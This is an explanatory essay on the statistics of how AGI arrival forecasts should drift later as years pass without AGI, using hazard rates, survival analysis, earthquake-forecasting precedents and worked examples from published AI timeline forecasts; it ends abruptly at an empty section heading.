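# How much an AGI arrival forecast should drift later when no news arrives

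## Why a forecast date moves when nothing happens

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, usually reach the public as a single year, but the forecaster has spread probability over many possible years. When one of those years ends without AGI, the forecaster has to move its probability to later years. The headline year therefore moves later even if the forecaster has learned nothing else. The same thing happens in any forecast of when something will occur, such as when a machine part will fail or a head of state will leave office, and statisticians have standard terms for it, mostly from medicine and engineering.

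If an event is certain to happen within ten years and equally likely to happen at any moment during them, each year holds 10% of the probability, and the 50-50 date is the end of year 5. If two years then pass without the event, eight equally likely years remain, each now holding 12.5%. The 50-50 date is now four years into those eight, at the end of year 6. It has moved one year later in two years, although the forecaster has learned only that the event has not happened yet.

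The terms that describe this, with the numbers from the example:

- The *arrival date* is the unknown date on which the event happens. Here it lies somewhere between now and the end of year 10.
- The *survival probability* for a given date is the probability that the event has not happened by then. Seen from the start, it is 80% for the end of year 2, 50% for the end of year 5 and zero for the end of year 10.
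- The *hazard* is the chance per year that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. It is 10% in year 1. In year 3 it is 12.5%, because that year holds 10 of the 80 points still in play, and in year 6 it is 20%. The hazard climbs although every year started with the same 10%. For AGI, Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* writes the yearly hazard as the probability of AGI next year given no AGI yet.
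- The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened: the end of year 5 at first, the end of year 6 two years later.
- The *elapsed probability* is the probability the earlier forecast gave to arrival in the period that has since passed. After two years it is 20%.

The same calculation applies to a real forecast. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides an older forecast by US presidential term. The forecast came from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. It gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after, with 24% left for all later terms. Suppose the current term ends in January 2029 with no transformative AI and no other news. The first 28% is then ruled out, and the remaining 72 points must be scaled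 up to total 100%. The next term's share rises from 35% to about 49%, and the median, which used to fall inside that term, moves to a few months past its end.

### A likely slip and an unlikely jump

This drift seems to break the rule that a forecaster who knows today that the date will be later next year should move it now.

Yudkowsky named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). The probability a person holds today must equal the average of the probabilities that person might hold after seeing the evidence, with each possibility weighted by its chance. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

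P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The idea is much older than the name. LessWrong's reference entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* also lists it as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. A sequence of forecasts that obeys it is a *martingale*, meaning that the expected next forecast, given what is known now, equals the current one.

But the rule fixes only the average, not how likely or how large each move is. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who strongly expects weak evidence in one direction must also see a small chance of strong evidence in the other. Waiting for an event is a very clear case of this. The table follows the ten-year example through its first year, with dates in years from the start.

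| At the end of year 1 | Chance | Probability of arrival by the end of year 5 | Expected arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event has happened | 10% | 100% | 0.5 |
| The event has not happened | 90% | 44.4% | 5.5 |
| Weighted average | | 50% | 5.0 |

The 44.4% is four remaining years out of nine. The 0.5 is the middle of year 1, the average date if the event falls in that year. Both averages equal the original forecast. The date has a 90% chance of moving half a year later and a 10% chance of moving earlier by an average of 4.5 years, and 0.9 × 0.5 equals 0.1 × 4.5. The probability has a 90% chance of falling by about 5.6 points, which offsets a 10% chance of rising by 50.

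So the forecaster should not move the date in advance. Giving "end of year 6" as the median at the outset would mean claiming a 50% chance of arrival by then, when the right figure is 60%. The date will almost certainly slip, but moving it is correct only once the year has passed without the event.

Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, describes the same pattern on forecasting platforms. It appears in questions about whether an event that could come at any time, such as a head of state's death or the outbreak of a conflict, will happen before a deadline. Tomorrow's probability is very likely to be slightly lower than today's, with a small chance of being much higher, and forecasters routinely lower their numbers a little as time passes. Those who try to anticipate the drift by going straight to 0% or 100% end up overconfident. Towards AI's *Bayesian Updating and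 the “Picture Becomes Clearer” Analogy* plots forecasts of a major earthquake that start at 50%. Each curve falls while no earthquake happens and jumps to 100% if one does. When information arrives in small pieces instead, the article's curves move up and down like share prices. An AGI forecast combines the two patterns, since the forecaster watches for AGI itself and also reads about new models and benchmarks in the meantime.

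The martingale property holds for the probability of a fixed event and for the mean arrival date, but not in general for the median, which is what published forecasts mostly report. The ten-year example does not show this difference because its probability is spread evenly, which makes the mean and median equal. With a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, the median starts at 6.9 years. A year later, it averages 7.2 years from the original forecast date, even after counting the cases in which the event has happened. A forecast with a long tail of late dates can therefore have a median that drifts later on average without any mistake by the forecaster.

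A larger reason the balance does not show up in practice is that it needs both rows of the table, and anyone reading a series of AGI forecasts sees only the second. If AGI had arrived, the series would have ended. Other news during the year can push an individual forecast in that row well away from 5.5, in either direction, but the mean date in that row, averaged over everything else the forecaster might have learned, is still 5.5 and not 5.

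### Date, wait and deadline

"Timelines got longer" can mean that the date moved later, that the remaining wait grew, or that arrival by some fixed deadline became less likely. These are different claims. After two uneventful years the example gives:

| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | end of year 5 | end of year 6 |
| Median wait from the present | 5 years | 4 years |
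| Probability of arrival by the end of year 5 | 50% | 37.5% |
| Probability of arrival within the next five years | 50% | 62.5% |

Each year without news, the forecast date moves half a year later, so the remaining wait shrinks by only half a year. A person can therefore be further from the forecast date than they once expected to be by now, but still closer to it than they were before. The last two rows are also easy to confuse. The probability of arrival "by the end of year 5" falls because the deadline is fixed and less time remains before it. The period covered by "within the next five years" always starts from the present, and here the probability of arrival in that period rises.

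Without other news, the median date never moves earlier and the probability of arrival by a fixed deadline never rises, because passing time removes probability only from the early end of the forecast. The wait until the median date shrinks in the example because the hazard rises every year. With a constant hazard, the wait would stay the same and the date would move a full year later each year. A falling hazard can make the wait grow.

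People often complain that predicted AI breakthroughs never get any closer. In a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, one reader is strongly suspicious of technology executives whose predicted breakthrough always stays the same number of years away. But a consistent forecaster who assumes a constant hazard would also report the same wait each year, so the pattern alone does not confirm the suspicion. The suspicion is stronger when an executive also says that progress is speeding up, because that executive presumably thinks the hazard is rising, and the predicted wait should then shrink.

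People also confuse the date with the wait when they ask who has changed their mind. *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?* is a LessWrong question thread for people whose latest estimate puts AGI further into the future than an earlier one did. One person replied that in 2015 they had expected AGI in roughly ten years, so around 2025, and that their newer median was around 2030. If the reply dates from about 2022, as it seems to, the date had moved five years later while the wait had dropped from ten years to eight. Whether that person's timelines had lengthened or shortened depends on which number one compares. Another reply said that most people who had predicted AGI would arrive before 2022 must since have moved their dates, because those dates had passed.

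### No change is the wrong benchmark for AGI

People who follow AGI forecasts mostly check whether each new date is earlier or later than the last, so they treat an unchanged date as neutral. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, a post from April 2026, makes this comparison for forecasters who had given at least two specific dates with some indication of uncertainty. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025 only Benjamin Todd did, while several moved theirs later. From January to April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier. The post's benchmark is that "Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update."

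That is wrong for forecasts in general, because conservation of expected evidence restricts the average update, not its direction. For AGI, the average is also skewed later, because every forecast in the chart comes from a world in which AGI had not arrived. With no other news, such a forecaster's date should move somewhat later. Some of the 2025 lengthening would therefore have happened without any disappointing news about AI. The moves earlier in the other years understate the news behind them, because that news first had to cancel the drift. The chart is too coarse to show how much, because it rounds all the forecasts to four dates and mixes several definitions of AGI.

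How much the benchmark matters depends on the size of the revision and the time between forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI at about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November of that year. Compared with jumps of twenty years, a correction for the months that had passed is too small to matter. The correction is also small for the group's latest revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. The two forecasts were less than three months apart, and at the ten-year example's rate, three months of waiting would add about six weeks.

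The benchmark also matters for judging forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the November revisions look like people making up for earlier failures to update. Whether predictable revisions are a sign of poor reasoning is a separate dispute, but anyone who wants to use revisions as evidence of poor reasoning first needs to know how a consistent forecaster's dates would have moved.

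Accounting for drift matters most when a forecast hardly moves. Kokotajlo's median reached 2027 in December 2022 and was still 2027 in January 2025. Unless he had given 2023 and 2024 no probability at all, two years without AGI should alone have pushed his date later. Since it stayed at 2027, either something else had pushed it earlier by about the same amount, or the drift was too small to show in a forecast he reported in whole years. In February 2025 he moved to 2028, citing chiefly an argument by two colleagues about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work. His median had then slipped one year in a little over two years, which is about what the ten-year example produces with no news at all.

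## Computing the drift from a stated forecast

The method used to rescale Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term works for any forecast. The steps are to remove the probability on dates that have passed, divide what remains by its total, and read off the new median, mean or deadline probability. This requires no opinion about AI beyond the original forecast, so anyone can do it for someone else's forecast.

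Write F(t) for the probability that the original forecast gave to arrival by date t. The elapsed probability p is F at the present date. For any later date t,

new probability of arrival by t = (F(t) − p) / (1 − p).

A forecast that gave probability P to arrival by a fixed deadline therefore gives (P − p) / (1 − p) now. In the ten-year example, this is (50 − 20)/80, or 37.5%.

The median has a shortcut. It is the date at which the expression above equals one half, and solving for F(t) gives

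F(new median) = (1 + p) / 2.

If a forecast gave AGI probability p of arriving by now and it hasn't arrived, the new median is the old (1 + p)/2 quantile, the date by which the old forecast gave arrival that much probability. When p is 20%, the new median is the old 60th percentile. Each two-point increase in p moves the median up one percentile of the old forecast. More generally, the new q quantile is the old p + q(1 − p) quantile, so when p is 20%, the new 10th percentile is the old 28th and the new 90th is the old 92nd.

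Statisticians who study how long patients and machine parts last use the same formula. *The Decreasing Percentile Residual Life Aging Notion* (Franco-Pereira, Lillo and Shaked, 2010) gives it for any percentile of the "residual life", or remaining wait. Adding the time already waited turns the result into a date. *reslife* (Wang, Crawford and colleagues, 2023) is software that computes the mean, median and other percentiles of the remaining wait for common distributions. In one of its examples, based on patient data, the median remaining wait falls from 4.2 years after one year to 2.9 years after ten. The median date therefore moves from 5.2 to 12.9 years after the start, a slip of 7.7 years in nine.

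When a forecast comes as a large set of simulated futures, the procedure is to discard every run in which the event has already happened and take the median of the rest. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues filtered their model's runs in the same way but with different evidence, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up AI progress by about as much as estimates from the evaluator METR implied. Even their most aggressive model-based forecast from August had put the chance of so large a speed-up by then at under 4%, so the filtered forecast depends on a small fraction of the original runs.

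Deleting the probability on past years and rescaling the rest fails only when the forecast put no probability on later years. A forecaster who was certain that AGI would arrive by 2030, for example, has nothing to rescale in 2031 if it hasn't arrived and has to make a new forecast.

### A January 2026 forecast carried to 2029

The shortcut gives a more exact date for the new median of Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast, which Ord divided by presidential term. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project separately gives the forecast's median as December 2030.

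Suppose January 2029 comes with no such AI and no other news. The elapsed probability is 28%, so the new median is the old 64th percentile. The old forecast gave 28% to the first term and 35% to the second, so it reached 63% in January 2033. It gave another 13% to the following four years. If that 13% is spread evenly, the one remaining point takes a little under four months, which puts the new median in spring 2033. The median has moved nearly two and a half years later over three years of waiting.

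Spreading probability evenly within each term is a crude assumption. It puts the old forecast's median in July 2031, about seven months later than the published median, because Kokotajlo had put more of the 35 points early in that term. The error is much smaller for the new median because it lies only one point past a date whose cumulative probability the split gives directly. Rounding matters about as much, since the new median could fall anywhere from about February to August 2033 if each published percentage is off by up to half a point.

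The January forecast would have ended up here if Kokotajlo had kept it, but he soon changed it. He also forecasts an earlier milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. By April, he had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

### Filling the gaps between published percentiles

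The quantile shortcut may need a percentile that the forecaster did not publish. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives each author's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates for the software-engineering milestone, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If an author's 10th-percentile date passes without the milestone, the elapsed probability is 10% and the new median is the old 55th percentile. That date lies between the published 50th and 90th percentiles, and its estimate depends heavily on how one interpolates between them.

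| | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 | Jun 2027 |
| Median | Nov 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2030 |
| 90th percentile | Apr 2030 | Jan 2050 | Oct 2070 |
| New median, straight line | Mar 2028 | Aug 2031 | Feb 2035 |
| New median, lognormal curve | Jan 2028 | Aug 2029 | Jan 2031 |

The straight-line method spreads the 40 percentage points of probability between the median and the 90th percentile evenly over the years between them. For Lifland, those years span four decades, so the milestone would be as likely in 2068 as in 2031. The lognormal method assumes that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve between the two published percentiles, which puts much more of the probability in the early years. It is the better choice when the 90th percentile is far away. For Kokotajlo, whose three dates are close together, the two methods differ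 by only about two months.

The group's November revision has since replaced these forecasts. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If 2028 begins with no such AI, no slowdown and no other news, a forecaster who gave 35% would move their median to the 67.5th percentile of their original forecast. One who gave 65% would move it to the 82.5th percentile, since their original median date would already have passed.

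Such large elapsed probabilities make the updated forecast depend heavily on the probabilities given to later years, which got the least attention when the forecast was made. Suppose that someone who gave 65% to arrival before 2028 had also given 80% to arrival before 2030. After an uneventful 2027, that 80% becomes 43%. If the original figure had been 85%, it would become 57%, and the new median would fall before 2030. The five-point difference grows to fourteen because dividing by the remaining 35% multiplies it by almost three. For a forecaster who had given 35% to arrival before 2028, the same five points would grow to fewer than eight. Anyone who wants to hold the more confident forecasters to their November numbers in 2028 will need to know what probabilities they gave for the 2030s.

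### The rate of drift

Over short periods it is easier to work with rates. Let M be the median date as seen from the present date s, and let f be the probability density, the amount of probability per year that the original forecast put at each date. The shortcut gives F(M) = (1 + F(s))/2. As s advances, both sides must change equally, so

f(M) × (rate at which M moves) = f(s) / 2.

The hazard at any date is the density there divided by the survival probability. By the definition of the median, the survival probability at M is half of what it is now, which absorbs the 2. The result is

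rate of the median date = h(now) / h(median date), in years per year.

Today's hazard and the hazard at the median date can both be taken from the original forecast without rescaling, because ruling out the dates that have passed multiplies the density and the survival probability by the same factor. Franco-Pereira and colleagues derive the rate of change of the median remaining wait as today's hazard divided by the hazard at the median date, minus one. The wait therefore shrinks if the hazard at the median date is higher than today's, and grows if it is lower.

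In Kokotajlo's January forecast, the average hazard was about 17% a year for the term that starts in 2029 and about 11% a year for the term after it. In January 2029, the median would fall just inside the later term, so the ratio of the current hazard to the hazard at the median would be about 1.5. The median would then move later by about a year and a half for every year that passed, and AGI would seem to be getting further away even though the forecaster had changed no assumptions.

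For the mean date, the balance between a likely slip and an unlikely jump gives the rate directly. Let m be the mean remaining wait. In a short interval of length d, the event happens with probability h × d, and the mean date then drops by m, to the present. Otherwise it slips a little. For the two to cancel on average, the slip must be h × m × d, so

rate of the mean date = h(now) × m, in years per year.

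*On Representing the Mean Residual Life in Terms of the Failure Rate* (Gupta and Bradley, 2008) gives the same relation for the remaining wait, which changes at a rate of h × m − 1. The 1 is subtracted because the present moves forward one year each year. At the start of the ten-year example, the hazard h is 10% per year and the mean wait m is five years, so the forecast date moves later by half a year per year.

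The same balance applies to Q, the probability of arrival by a fixed deadline. Q jumps to 1 with probability h × d, so if the event does not happen, Q must fall at a rate of h(now) × (1 − Q) per year. With a 10% hazard and a Q of 50%, Q falls at a rate of five percentage points a year.

A whole period needs no calculus. The mean date moves later by

p / (1 − p) × (old mean date − average arrival date within the elapsed period).

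After the first year of the ten-year example, this is 1/9 of 4.5 years, or half a year.

### When other news arrives too

If the forecaster also learns other things during the period, the formulas for the mean and the deadline probability still hold on average, because both quantities are martingales.

The original mean is a weighted average of two cases:

old mean = p × (mean if the event happens in the period) + (1 − p) × (mean if it does not).

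The last term is the no-news forecast. Other news divides the non-arrival case into smaller cases, some with earlier means and some with later ones. The average of these means, weighted by the forecaster's probability for each case, is the mean for non-arrival as a whole. For these two summaries, no-news drift therefore equals average drift given non-arrival. The probabilities are the forecaster's own, so someone with a different view of AI could reasonably expect a different average.

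Unlike the mean, the median can shift on average when news arrives. Suppose that, after an uneventful period, the event has a 40% chance of happening in 2030, 20% in 2032 and 40% in 2060. The median is 2032 and the mean is about 2042. Now suppose that news will reveal whether the date is 2060. There is a 40% chance that it is, which would move the median to 2060, and a 60% chance that it is not, which would move the median to 2030. Weighted by their probabilities, those medians average 2042, ten years later than the median without the news, while the average of the two means is unchanged.

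In that example, the news moved the average median later because the forecast had a long tail of late dates, whereas a long tail of early dates would have moved it earlier. If news revealed the exact arrival date, every median would become the true date, and the average of the medians would equal the mean of the original forecast. Most AGI forecasts have a long late tail and a mean well after the median, so the no-news formula will usually understate how far their medians should move later on average. The size of this understatement depends on how much the forecaster expects to learn, which hardly any forecasters publish.

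### Which summary to track

The summaries behave differently for the January forecast. Calculating a mean requires assuming an average date for the last 24% of arrivals. The table gives results for 2050 and 2100, with the rest of the probability placed at the middle of each period.

| | January 2026 | January 2029, no arrival or other news |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival by January 2033 | 63% | 49% |
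| Probability of arrival by January 2037 | 76% | 67% |
| Median date | December 2030 | spring 2033 |
| Mean date, late arrivals averaging 2050 | early 2035 | early 2038 |
| Mean date, late arrivals averaging 2100 | early 2047 | late 2054 |

Changing the average of the late tail from 2050 to 2100 does not affect the first three rows, but it raises the drift in the mean from about three years to more than seven. Few forecasters have a considered view on which average is right. Franco-Pereira and colleagues prefer percentiles in survival studies for the same reason. The mean of a heavy-tailed distribution depends strongly on the longest durations, and a single long survivor can shift an estimate of it.

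Besides the averaging property, the mean wait has the advantage that a full record of how it changes without news determines the forecaster's whole distribution. This follows from rearranging Gupta and Bradley's relation, which gives the hazard as (1 + rate of change of the mean wait) / mean wait. A full record of the median wait is not enough to determine the distribution. Franco-Pereira and colleagues construct two different distributions whose remaining wait, at one chosen percentile, is the same at every moment, so two forecasters who assume different hazards could report the same median forever if no news arrived.

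The deadline probability is the best summary for measuring drift. Its formula needs only two numbers from the old forecast, P and p, and requires no assumption about the tail. The formula also gives the average drift when other news arrives. But the deadline probability leaves out everything after the deadline, so a forecaster who moves half of all probability from 2040 to 2060 will report the same chance of arrival by 2035. It also works only if the forecaster keeps giving a number for the same calendar date. Most published series give medians instead, and for those the quantile shortcut is the practical choice.

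The most likely single year, or mode, is a poor measure of drift. Deleting the past and rescaling the rest leaves the peak of a forecast where it was, so the mode doesn't move until the peak has passed, and then it jumps to the most likely remaining year. Comparing a mode with a different summary is worse. If an earlier mode is compared with a later median, a forecast with a late tail appears to slip even if nothing in it has changed. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the group's old modal year with either Kokotajlo's new median or the result of running the group's model with every input set to its median value. That result can differ noticeably from the median of the model's simulations. It also comes from a single run, which contains no distribution, so its drift can't be computed by deleting and rescaling.

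### Probability on "never"

Some forecasters think AGI may never be built, for instance because a catastrophe or a permanent ban comes first. Any nonzero probability of "never" makes the mean arrival date undefined, or infinite if "never" counts as an infinitely late date. The median is still defined, but it becomes "never" once the probability of "never" exceeds 50%.

Let v be the original probability that AGI never arrives, and p the original probability that it arrives by today. If it hasn't arrived, the chance that it ever will is (1 − v − p) / (1 − p). This falls to one half when p reaches 1 − 2v. If v is 20%, that happens when p reaches 60%, and from then on the median forecast is "never".

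*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) applies the same arithmetic to a search for a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk, where it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives the chance that the letter is in the desk after someone has opened n drawers and found them empty as (8 − n)/(10 − n), which falls to 50% after six drawers.

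| Empty drawers | Elapsed probability | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 40% | 67% | 17% |
| 6 | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| 7 | 70% | 33% | 33% |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. With each empty drawer, the searcher should think it less likely that the letter is in the desk but more likely that it is in the next drawer. Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might telephone between 10 and 11 in the morning. By half past ten, the geneticist rightly thought the call less likely to come at all. He was also right to be more nervous about putting another bottle of flies to sleep, because a call in the next few minutes had become more likely and would ruin the inspection. Someone waiting for AGI could likewise come to think it more likely to arrive next year but less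 likely to arrive at all.

The median switches to "never" much sooner if the forecast starts with a larger probability on never. In another of their problems, a tourist waits at night for a bus, and there is a 40% chance that the bus has stopped running. If it is still running, it is equally likely to come at any time in the next half hour. After ten minutes without a bus, the median arrival time is "never".

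The same threshold applies to any late date in a forecast. If the forecast puts a share w of its probability after that date, the median passes the date once the elapsed probability exceeds 1 − 2w. Kokotajlo's January forecast put 24% after January 2037, so its median would pass that date once 52% had elapsed. Half would have elapsed by December 2030, so this would happen during 2031. About five years after he published the forecast, its median would have moved from the end of 2030 to 2037, with no news except that AGI had not arrived.

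A forecaster whose mean date is undefined can instead report the mean or median date on the assumption that AGI does arrive at some point, but this leaves out part of the drift. In the desk problem, assuming that the letter is in the desk, six failures move the median drawer only from between the fourth and fifth to between the seventh and eighth. They also raise the chance that the letter is not in the desk from 20% to 50%, which the conditional median doesn't show. The conditional mean also loses the martingale property, because news can change the chance of arrival as well as its timing. A forecaster who reports a conditional date therefore also needs to publish the probability that AGI never arrives, and to update both.

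Conditions such as "no substantial deliberate slowdown" or "as fast as is technically feasible" rule out a permanent ban, which is one way AGI might never arrive. A forecast with such a condition should therefore give "never" a lower probability than the same person's unconditional forecast, and its median will take longer to change from a date to "never". The deadline formula needs no adjustment for "never", because it already includes that probability in the chance that AGI has not arrived by the deadline.

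## How the assumed hazard sets the size of the drift

Forecasts with the same median may need to slip by different amounts, because they can divide their probability very differently between early and late years. Suppose six forecasters each use a different standard distribution for the waiting time, all with a median of ten years, and five years then pass without AGI or any other news.

| Shape of the forecast | Elapsed probability | New median, in years from the start | Hazard at year 5 | Hazard at the new median | Current drift, in years per year |
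|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 3 years | 5% | 10.2 | 3.5% | 28% | 0.1 |
| Weibull, shape 2 | 16% | 11.2 | 6.9% | 15.5% | 0.4 |
| Uniform over 20 years | 25% | 12.5 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 0.5 |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | 24% | 13.6 | 8.3% | 7.4% | 1.1 |
| Exponential | 29% | 15.0 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 1.0 |
| Weibull, shape ½ | 39% | 29.1 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 2.4 |

The current drift is the hazard at year 5 divided by the hazard at the new median.

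The normal forecast is a bell curve centred on year 10, which suits something like a building project with a completion date. It gives the first five years so little probability that if they pass without AGI, the median moves only to the old 52nd percentile. That is about two months later, because probability is dense around year 10. The drift is this small because the hazard rises steeply, reaching eight times its year-5 level by the median.

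In the Weibull family, the hazard rises or falls as a power of the time elapsed. With shape 2 it rises in proportion to time, so at year 5 it is a little under half of what it will be at year 11.2. The uniform forecast is the earlier ten-year example stretched to twenty years, and it drifts at the same rate of half a year per year. An exponential forecast has a constant hazard, so the ratio of the hazards at any two times is exactly one. With a Weibull shape of ½ the hazard falls from the first day, and the median almost triples in five years. Someone might hold such a forecast if they thought current methods would either work soon or stall.

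The uniform and lognormal forecasts have almost the same elapsed probability, but the lognormal median slips by 3.6 years and the uniform median by 2.5. In both cases the new median is close to the old 62nd percentile. The uniform forecast reaches that percentile sooner because it assigns 5% to every year, while the lognormal forecast assigns only about 4% to year 10 and less to each year after that. So the drift depends on how much probability has passed and on how thinly the forecaster spread the rest over later years.

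### Why the first quiet year can mislead

A lognormal forecast with a median of ten years and a sigma of 1 gives roughly a two-thirds chance of a wait between 3.7 and 27 years. The median arrival date moves later by about 0.1 years in the first quiet year, 0.6 in the second, 0.8 in the third, 1.0 in the fourth and 1.1 in the fifth. The hazard starts at zero, climbs to about 8.4% a year shortly after year 6 and then declines slowly. The remaining median wait shrinks from ten years to about eight and a half over the first three and a half years, then grows, returning to ten years between years 11 and 12.

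Someone who watched this forecast for one year would conclude that the drift is too small to matter. But assuming that the forecast slips by one year every year, as it would under a constant hazard, would overestimate the five-year drift by 1.4 years.

The near-zero start also depends on the date from which the forecaster starts the curve. At the end of year 5, the old forecast has a median 8.6 years away, and another quiet year would move that date about fourteen months later. If the forecaster instead draws a new lognormal curve starting today, with the same sigma and the same 8.6-year median, another quiet year would move the date only about two months later, because the new curve assumes that AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the next few months. A forecaster who refits a curve like this every year will therefore report very little drift, for reasons unrelated to AI.

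### The earthquake precedent

Seismologists have argued for decades about whether a long quiet period should make the next event seem closer. In the traditional seismic cycle model, the hazard is lowest just after a big earthquake, when the fault has released its stress, and builds over the years (Toledo Blade, 2004). On this view, a fault that has been quiet for a long time is overdue.

Davis, Jackson and Kagan (1989), in *The longer it has been since the last earthquake*, argued that the opposite can be true. They assumed lognormal intervals between large earthquakes and treated the current quiet period, or "seismic drought", as evidence about a fault's average interval. As a drought continued, their estimate of the average grew, and once the drought was longer than that average, the estimated risk began to fall. For Parkfield in California, they estimated about a 34% chance of a magnitude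 6 earthquake in the next five years, much lower than earlier estimates, and expected the figure to fall with every uneventful year after 1988. Their method made little difference on the Mojave segment of the San Andreas Fault, where the record included ten earthquakes and the drought was only just approaching the average interval.

Sornette and Knopoff, in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, showed that a lognormal distribution can produce the same result even when the average interval is known exactly. Under Gupta and Bradley's relation, the mean wait grows whenever hazard × mean wait is greater than 1. Sornette and Knopoff express the same condition using R, the area under the survival curve from the present onwards. The mean wait eventually grows if R falls more slowly than an exponential curve, and eventually shrinks if R falls faster.

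Their classification covers most of the shapes that forecasters use:

| Distribution of the wait | Mean wait at first | Mean wait after a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | constant | constant |
| Uniform, or Weibull with shape above 1 | shrinks | shrinks |
| Weibull with shape below 1 | grows | grows |
| Lognormal or power law | shrinks | grows |
| Power law with a maximum wait | grows | shrinks |

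These results are for the mean wait, and the median wait can change direction at a different time. In the ten-year lognormal forecast, the mean wait starts to grow after about two and a half years, a year before the median wait does.

The two power laws differ only in whether there is a maximum wait. With no maximum and an exponent of 3, which Sornette and Knopoff use in an example, the mean remaining wait is always half the time already waited, so it is five years after ten and twenty after forty. With a maximum of 100 years, the forecast is almost the same after ten years. After 90 years, however, the remaining probability is spread nearly evenly over the last ten, and the mean remaining wait shrinks as it would in a uniform forecast. Whether the mean remaining wait grows or shrinks over time therefore depends on a maximum that may be longer than any wait yet observed.

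Sornette and Knopoff warn that one cannot tell from a finite record whether such a limit exists, because the next interval may be longer than any before it. They call extrapolating to very long intervals "exceedingly dangerous", since it rests on few observations or none. Morton reports in *Reassessing California's overdue earthquake tab* that by 2018 the San Andreas, San Jacinto and Hayward faults had gone 100 years without a major earthquake, longer than any earlier gap in the past ten centuries. Anyone who had treated the previous longest gap as the maximum would have been wrong.

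Earthquakes happen often enough to test the assumed hazard. In *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, Kagan and Jackson (1991) checked a 1979 forecast that marked zones of high, medium and low earthquake potential around the Pacific. More than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above followed in ten years, enough to reject with high confidence the idea that potential increases after a long quiet period. Areas with recent earthquakes were more dangerous than usual, and quiet areas mostly stayed quiet. This is strong evidence against calling a quiet region overdue, but weaker evidence that the hazard on any one fault falls with time, because some of the quiet regions may always have had a low hazard. A more recent model, described in Northwestern University's *Forecasting earthquakes that get off schedule* (2023), uses the order and timing of all previous earthquakes instead of only the time since the last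 one, which helps explain why earthquakes come in clusters.

AGI has never arrived, so forecasters have no completed waits to which they could fit a distribution. They have to base the shape of the hazard on an argument about what drives AI progress and how long that progress can continue.

### Reasons for a rising hazard

Suppose that AGI arrives when AI reaches some level of capability, and nobody knows which level that is. The hazard is then

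progress per year × chance that the next unit of progress is enough, given that none has been so far.

The hazard could be set per doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes half the time. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives the doubling time as seven months until the middle of 2024 and about four months since. If each further doubling had a 5% chance of producing AGI, the faster doubling alone would have raised the hazard from about 9% to 15% a year.

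The second factor can rise too. If there is a highest level of capability that AGI could plausibly require, each doubling that falls short rules out some of the lower levels and makes the next doubling more likely to reach the threshold. The hazard climbs in a uniform forecast for the same reason, except that years are ruled out instead of levels of capability. If there is no highest level, the second factor can stay flat or fall.

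Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a forecast with a rising hazard. In August 2025 it put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research at about 15% by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033, which implies an average hazard of about 5% a year until 2029 and 11% a year for the next four years. Part of the reasoning was that AI research might speed up substantially once AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which was four years away on the trend at the time. The January forecast had shorter timelines, with chances of 25% and 50% by the same dates, but its hazard also rose, from about 7% to 10% a year.

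By November 2026 some of that speed-up had apparently begun. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would be unsurprising. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under the formula above, a lasting speed-up of that size makes the hazard 1.7 times as high, before counting the capability gained along the way.

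Their simple extrapolations mostly predict that an AI researcher better than the best humans will arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A forecast based only on those dates would look like the normal one in the table, with a steeply rising hazard and almost no drift until the dates were close. But the extrapolations rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement makes the forecast look more certain than it is.

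### Reasons for a hazard that peaks and falls

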